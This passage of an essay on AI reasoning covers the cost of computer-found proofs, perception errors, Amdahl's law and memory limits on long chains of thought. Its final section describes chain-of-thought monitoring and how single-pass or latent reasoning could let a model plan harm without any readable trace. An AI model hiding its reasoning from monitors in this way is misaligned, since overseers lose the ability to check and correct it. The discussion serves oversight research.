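Weaker evidence also counts against the claim about the cost of searching. Binder estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes solution cost about $2.7 million, consistent with OpenAI's figure of "millions of dollars". The average for nine other solved problems with usable data was only about $110. These figures are very uncertain because companies publish little about their runs. The figures also leave out spending on unsolved problems, so a company that spent $110 on each of 1,000 problems and solved ten would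 have paid $11,000 per solution.

OpenAI's use of the Euler result suggests that progress on one deep problem can help with another, at least when the two are closely related. OpenAI tried its system on all the open Millennium problems but reported a solution to only one. The others received less computing, so they were not a fair test of the system.

The essay was right that a single pass is not enough. None of the published accounts describes a model that produced one of these proofs as a direct answer. The essay also said that new architectures would be necessary. Outsiders can't fully judge that claim because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the designs of their internal models, some of which might loop their layers. But the systems clearly wrote a great deal, as the reply predicted they would need to.

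These results therefore count against the essay without supporting the strong claim about scale.

### When the mistake is in the looking

Longer reasoning may do little for a model that has misread a picture, because written steps can only use what the network has already taken from the picture. If a model sees four chairs where there are five, it can divide the total cost correctly by four and still get the wrong price per chair. The error is like the wrong arrangements that Xin inserted into the box-swapping problems, except that it comes before the first step. More reasoning can help only if it makes the model look again and notice something new.

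The same model could therefore prove a difficult theorem and miscount objects in a photograph. Better vision, a sharper image or a tool that enlarges part of the picture may improve the count more than much longer reasoning would.

### More chips or faster chips

Sequential steps also limit how quickly a model can answer. The standard way to calculate this is Amdahl's law, which Liu and colleagues cite in support of the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence and n processors can divide the rest perfectly, the job runs faster by a factor of

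1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one chip and ten of those hours are sequential. These are the times with more chips and with faster ones:

| Number of chips | Time with ordinary chips | Time with chips twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| 10 | 19 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 100 | 10.9 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 10.0 hours | 5.0 hours |

Going from 100 chips to 10,000 saves less than an hour, while doubling the speed of the original 100 saves more than five hours. No number of ordinary chips can bring the time below ten hours.

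A single chain of thought is an extreme case, because the model can't generate a token until it has generated the one before. To generate each token, the hardware must read the weights it needs from memory. If those weights fill 50 gigabytes and a chip can read 5,000 gigabytes per second, the chip can add at most 100 tokens per second to one chain. A chain of a million tokens takes at least 2.8 hours.

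Several chips can share this work. If each of eight chips holds an eighth of the weights, reading them takes 21 minutes over the whole chain. But the chips have to exchange results in every layer. If that takes 10 microseconds per layer in a 61-layer model, the exchanges add about ten minutes. Adding chips can reduce the reading time but not the exchange time. A thousand extra chips are more useful for running other chains at the same time.

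Liu and colleagues conclude that future progress depends partly on faster sequential processors and on moving less data. Their example is the Cerebras CS-3, a computer built around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, which keeps its memory very close to its processors. The number of chips a company has, or their total operations per second, is therefore a poor guide to how soon it can finish one long piece of reasoning, and a better guide to how many pieces it can run at once.

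Changing the task sometimes reduces the computation needed. Liu and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly check whether a number is prime, while finding its factors appears to be much harder, so asking a coarser question may avoid most of the work. Keeping the right information also saves steps. A program can easily predict the next frame of a video if it has kept track of where everything is. If it has lost track of a ball behind a wall, it may have to work through every bounce since the ball was last visible.

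### Reasoning that people can read

The need for written steps has a safety benefit. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that when a task is hard enough, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. People or other models can then read the text for signs that the model intends to cause harm. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of a habit learned in training, and further training could change that habit.

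As models get better at answering directly, less of their reasoning has to appear in text. If GPT-6 Astra can do in one pass some tasks that take people half an hour, it could also do some planning that would take a person that long without writing anything down. Latent reasoning could remove much more of the reasoning from the text, because it uses numbers that nobody can simply read. A company that adopts it to save time or tokens may lose a way to check what its model is doing.

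Even reasoning in plain text can be too long to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes run, so thorough monitoring has to rely on other models. Finished work can also be hard to follow. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found one of OpenAI's published proofs impossible to read without help from AI.

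Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct without anyone reading the reasoning that led to it. No comparable program exists for most of the work people give to agents, such as negotiating a contract or managing a company's accounts. For that work, reading an agent's written reasoning may be one of the few ways to find out why it did what it did.
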